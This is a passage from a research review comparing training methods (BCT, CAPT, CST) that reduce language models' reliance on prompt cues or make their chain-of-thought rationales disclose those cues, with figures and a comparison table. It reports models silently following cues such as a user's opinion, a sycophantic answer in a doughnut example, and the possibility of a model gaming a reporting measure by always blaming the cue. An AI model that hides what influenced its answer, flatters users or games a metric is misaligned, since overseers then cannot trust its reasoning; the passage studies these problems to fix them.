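BCT failed most clearly on the bias from the order of two responses, where it did no better than the control, possibly because there is no specific text for the model to ignore. The researchers also could not train directly against this bias, because they cannot write a version of the prompt in which the options have no order. BCT also did not make the model more consistent when they reworded questions.

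The loss in accuracy was small. On clean prompts, GPT-3.5 scored 62.9% before training, 61.5% after BCT and 61.1% after the control training. In a test with few-shot examples, both BCT and the control training lowered accuracy from 74% to about 71%. On tasks that require repeating a user's mistake, accuracy fell from 52.4% to 45.0%, so the model may have become somewhat too ready to ignore what users write.

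BCT made biased answers less common, but the rationales for those that remained were no more likely to mention the cue. Chua and colleagues read 1,040 responses in which the answer matched the cue. For most types of cue, no rationale mentioned it before or after training. When the cue was a user's suggestion, 4% of rationales mentioned it before BCT and none did afterward. BCT did reduce the share of MMLU rationales that were both biased and coherent, the kind most likely to convince a reader, from 27.2% to 15.1%.

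Gui and Ji's training method, CAPT, is narrower. A language model replaces the events in each problem with random letters, and the researchers fine-tune a small model on the result. New problems go through the same replacement. After training on 100 PrOntoQA problems with rationales, Qwen2.5-3B scored 82.50% on unlikely events, compared with 70.75% after ordinary fine-tuning. On the original events, it scored 87.50% with CAPT and 99.50% without. Gui and Ji say that such losses stay within 3%, but this one was 12 points. With 90% of the data, CAPT scored 93.00% on unlikely events, compared with 74.00% for ordinary fine-tuning, and lost only half a point on the original events.

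### Training a model to report cues

*Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (Hase and Potts, 2026) presents a method, CST, that trains a model to write rationales that reveal whether a cue made a difference to its answer. CST does not try to stop the model from following the cue.

The model answers each question with and without the cue. A second language model, the simulator, reads the question with the cue, the rationale and the answer, and predicts how the first model would answer without the cue. The rationale counts as faithful if the prediction is correct:

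F = 1[ g(x_o, r_o, y_o, x_c) = y_c ]

Here g is the simulator, x is the question, r is the rationale and y is the answer. The subscript o marks the question with the cue, and c marks the question without it. If the prediction is wrong, the model rewrites its rationale to state the cue's influence and tries again, up to ten times. Training then makes the successful rationales more probable and the misleading ones less probable.

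In one example, a user describes eating her husband's last doughnut and says she doesn't think this was morally unacceptable. Before training, gpt-oss-120b agreed and called it a minor matter. After training, it still agreed, but first argued that the act was inconsiderate and then wrote, "I will adjust my response to align with your perspective." A reader can tell from this that the model would have answered differently without the user's opinion.

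A model could game a simple measure of reporting by blaming the cue every time. To prevent this, Hase and Potts combine recall, the share of real influences that the simulator detects, with the false positive rate, the share of unaffected answers that it wrongly attributes to the cue:

G-mean = √( recall · (1 − false positive rate) )

A model that always attributes its answer to the cue has a recall of 1 and a false positive rate of 1, so it scores zero. On SNLI, a test of whether one sentence follows from another, CST raised recall for gpt-oss-120b from 12% to 87% while the false positive rate stayed below 3%. The accuracy of a simulator given only the answers hardly changed, which indicates that the improvement came from the rationales.

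The improvement carried over to cues not used in training, where the G-mean rose from 35% to 70% for Qwen3-235B and from 35% to 61% for the much smaller Qwen3-4B. The larger model was no better at disclosing cues at first, but it improved more with training. Task accuracy usually changed by no more than 1 or 2 points.

Prompting was much less effective than CST. Hase and Potts asked Qwen3-235B for exhaustive reasoning, gave it a definition of faithfulness and described the test to it. Describing the test helped, but CST's G-mean was still 25 points higher than the best prompt's. Varying the amount of reasoning made little difference for gpt-oss-120b.

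CST hardly worked for cues against an option, such as a fake comment that marks it as incorrect. The G-mean rose from 53% to 57% for these cues, but from 34% to 72% for cues in favour of an option. The cues that the paper describes are also explicit statements, such as a user's opinion or a leaked answer key. A pattern across several demonstrations may be harder for a model to report, as the articulation tests with reordered options suggest.

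### Comparing the remedies

Reducing bias and getting rationales to report it more often can lead to quite different results. As an invented example, suppose that a cue changes 40 of 100 answers and that the rationales report its influence in 10% of those cases, which leaves 36 unreported changes. Training that halves the cue's influence but leaves the reporting rate the same results in 20 changed answers, 18 of them unreported. Training that only raises the reporting rate to 80% leaves all 40 changed answers, but just 8 are unreported. The first kind of training is better for someone who uses the answers directly, while the second is better for someone who checks every rationale, provided they correct or discard the affected answers.

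Methods that lower bias can't be ranked by their published gains. The studies use different units, such as accuracy, F1 and biased reasoning rates, and even within one unit the order can depend on whether reductions are given in points or percentages. BCT lowered the biased reasoning rate by 31 points (60%) for black squares and by 20 points (87%) for a user's suggestion. The baselines differ too, and measuring BCT against an untrained model includes part of the control training's effect in BCT's gain.

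Entity replacement looks powerful partly because the text contradicted the model's memory in every test item. If only 5% of items had such a conflict, a gain of 20 points on those items would raise overall accuracy by one point, and a loss of slightly more than one point on the other items would cancel it. Models with a strong initial bias also have more room to improve, and many of the models in these studies are several generations old.

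A fair comparison would test each remedy on the same current models, cues and prompts, with the same number of responses, and would report results with and without the cue. The table takes each remedy's results from its own study, so it is a guide to what each remedy requires rather than a fair comparison. "Same tests" means the study measured the gain on ordinary items, so there is no separate figure for clean accuracy.

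| Remedy | Access needed | Labelled data needed | Must the cue be known? | Measured gain | Effect on clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contextual calibration | output probabilities | only the demonstrations | no | depends on the initial label preference | can fall if the preference was justified |
| Demonstrations of random length | prompt | a balanced pool | no | counteracted a fine-tuned length bias | no single figure |
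| Entity replacement | prompt | none | yes, the names | up to 20.5 points in exact match | tested only on conflicts |
| X²-ICL | prompt | 8 demonstrations and one explanation per label | no | 1.9 to 6.6 points on shifted tests | −7.7 to +3.2 points |
| SRVF | text output and a trained supervisor | 5 to 50 sentences per relation | no | 3.2 to 10.7 points in F1, Llama-2-7b-chat | same tests |
| ECI2D | text output and a Python interpreter | training problems with answers | no | 0.1 to 9.2 points over an answer filter | same tests |
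| Causal Prompting | text output, up to 120 responses | training examples | no | 5.2 points on altered reviews, Llama-3-8B | −0.8 points |
| DDbias | prompt | examples free of the hidden bias | no | average error from 23.8 to 16.7 with 60 examples | no figure |
| ReBE | weights, to train added tokens | examples with labels and groups | yes | highest MaxTG from 0.468 to 0.322, OPT-6.7B | about −3 points |
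| CAPT | fine-tuning | 100 problems with rationales | yes, the type of wording | 11.8 points on unlikely events | −12 points |
| BCT | fine-tuning | none | one cue for training | average bias on new cues from 43 to 27 points (control: 38) | −1.4 points |
| CST | fine-tuning | the model's own answers | some cues for training | better reporting only: recall from 12% to 87% on SNLI | usually within 1 to 2 points |
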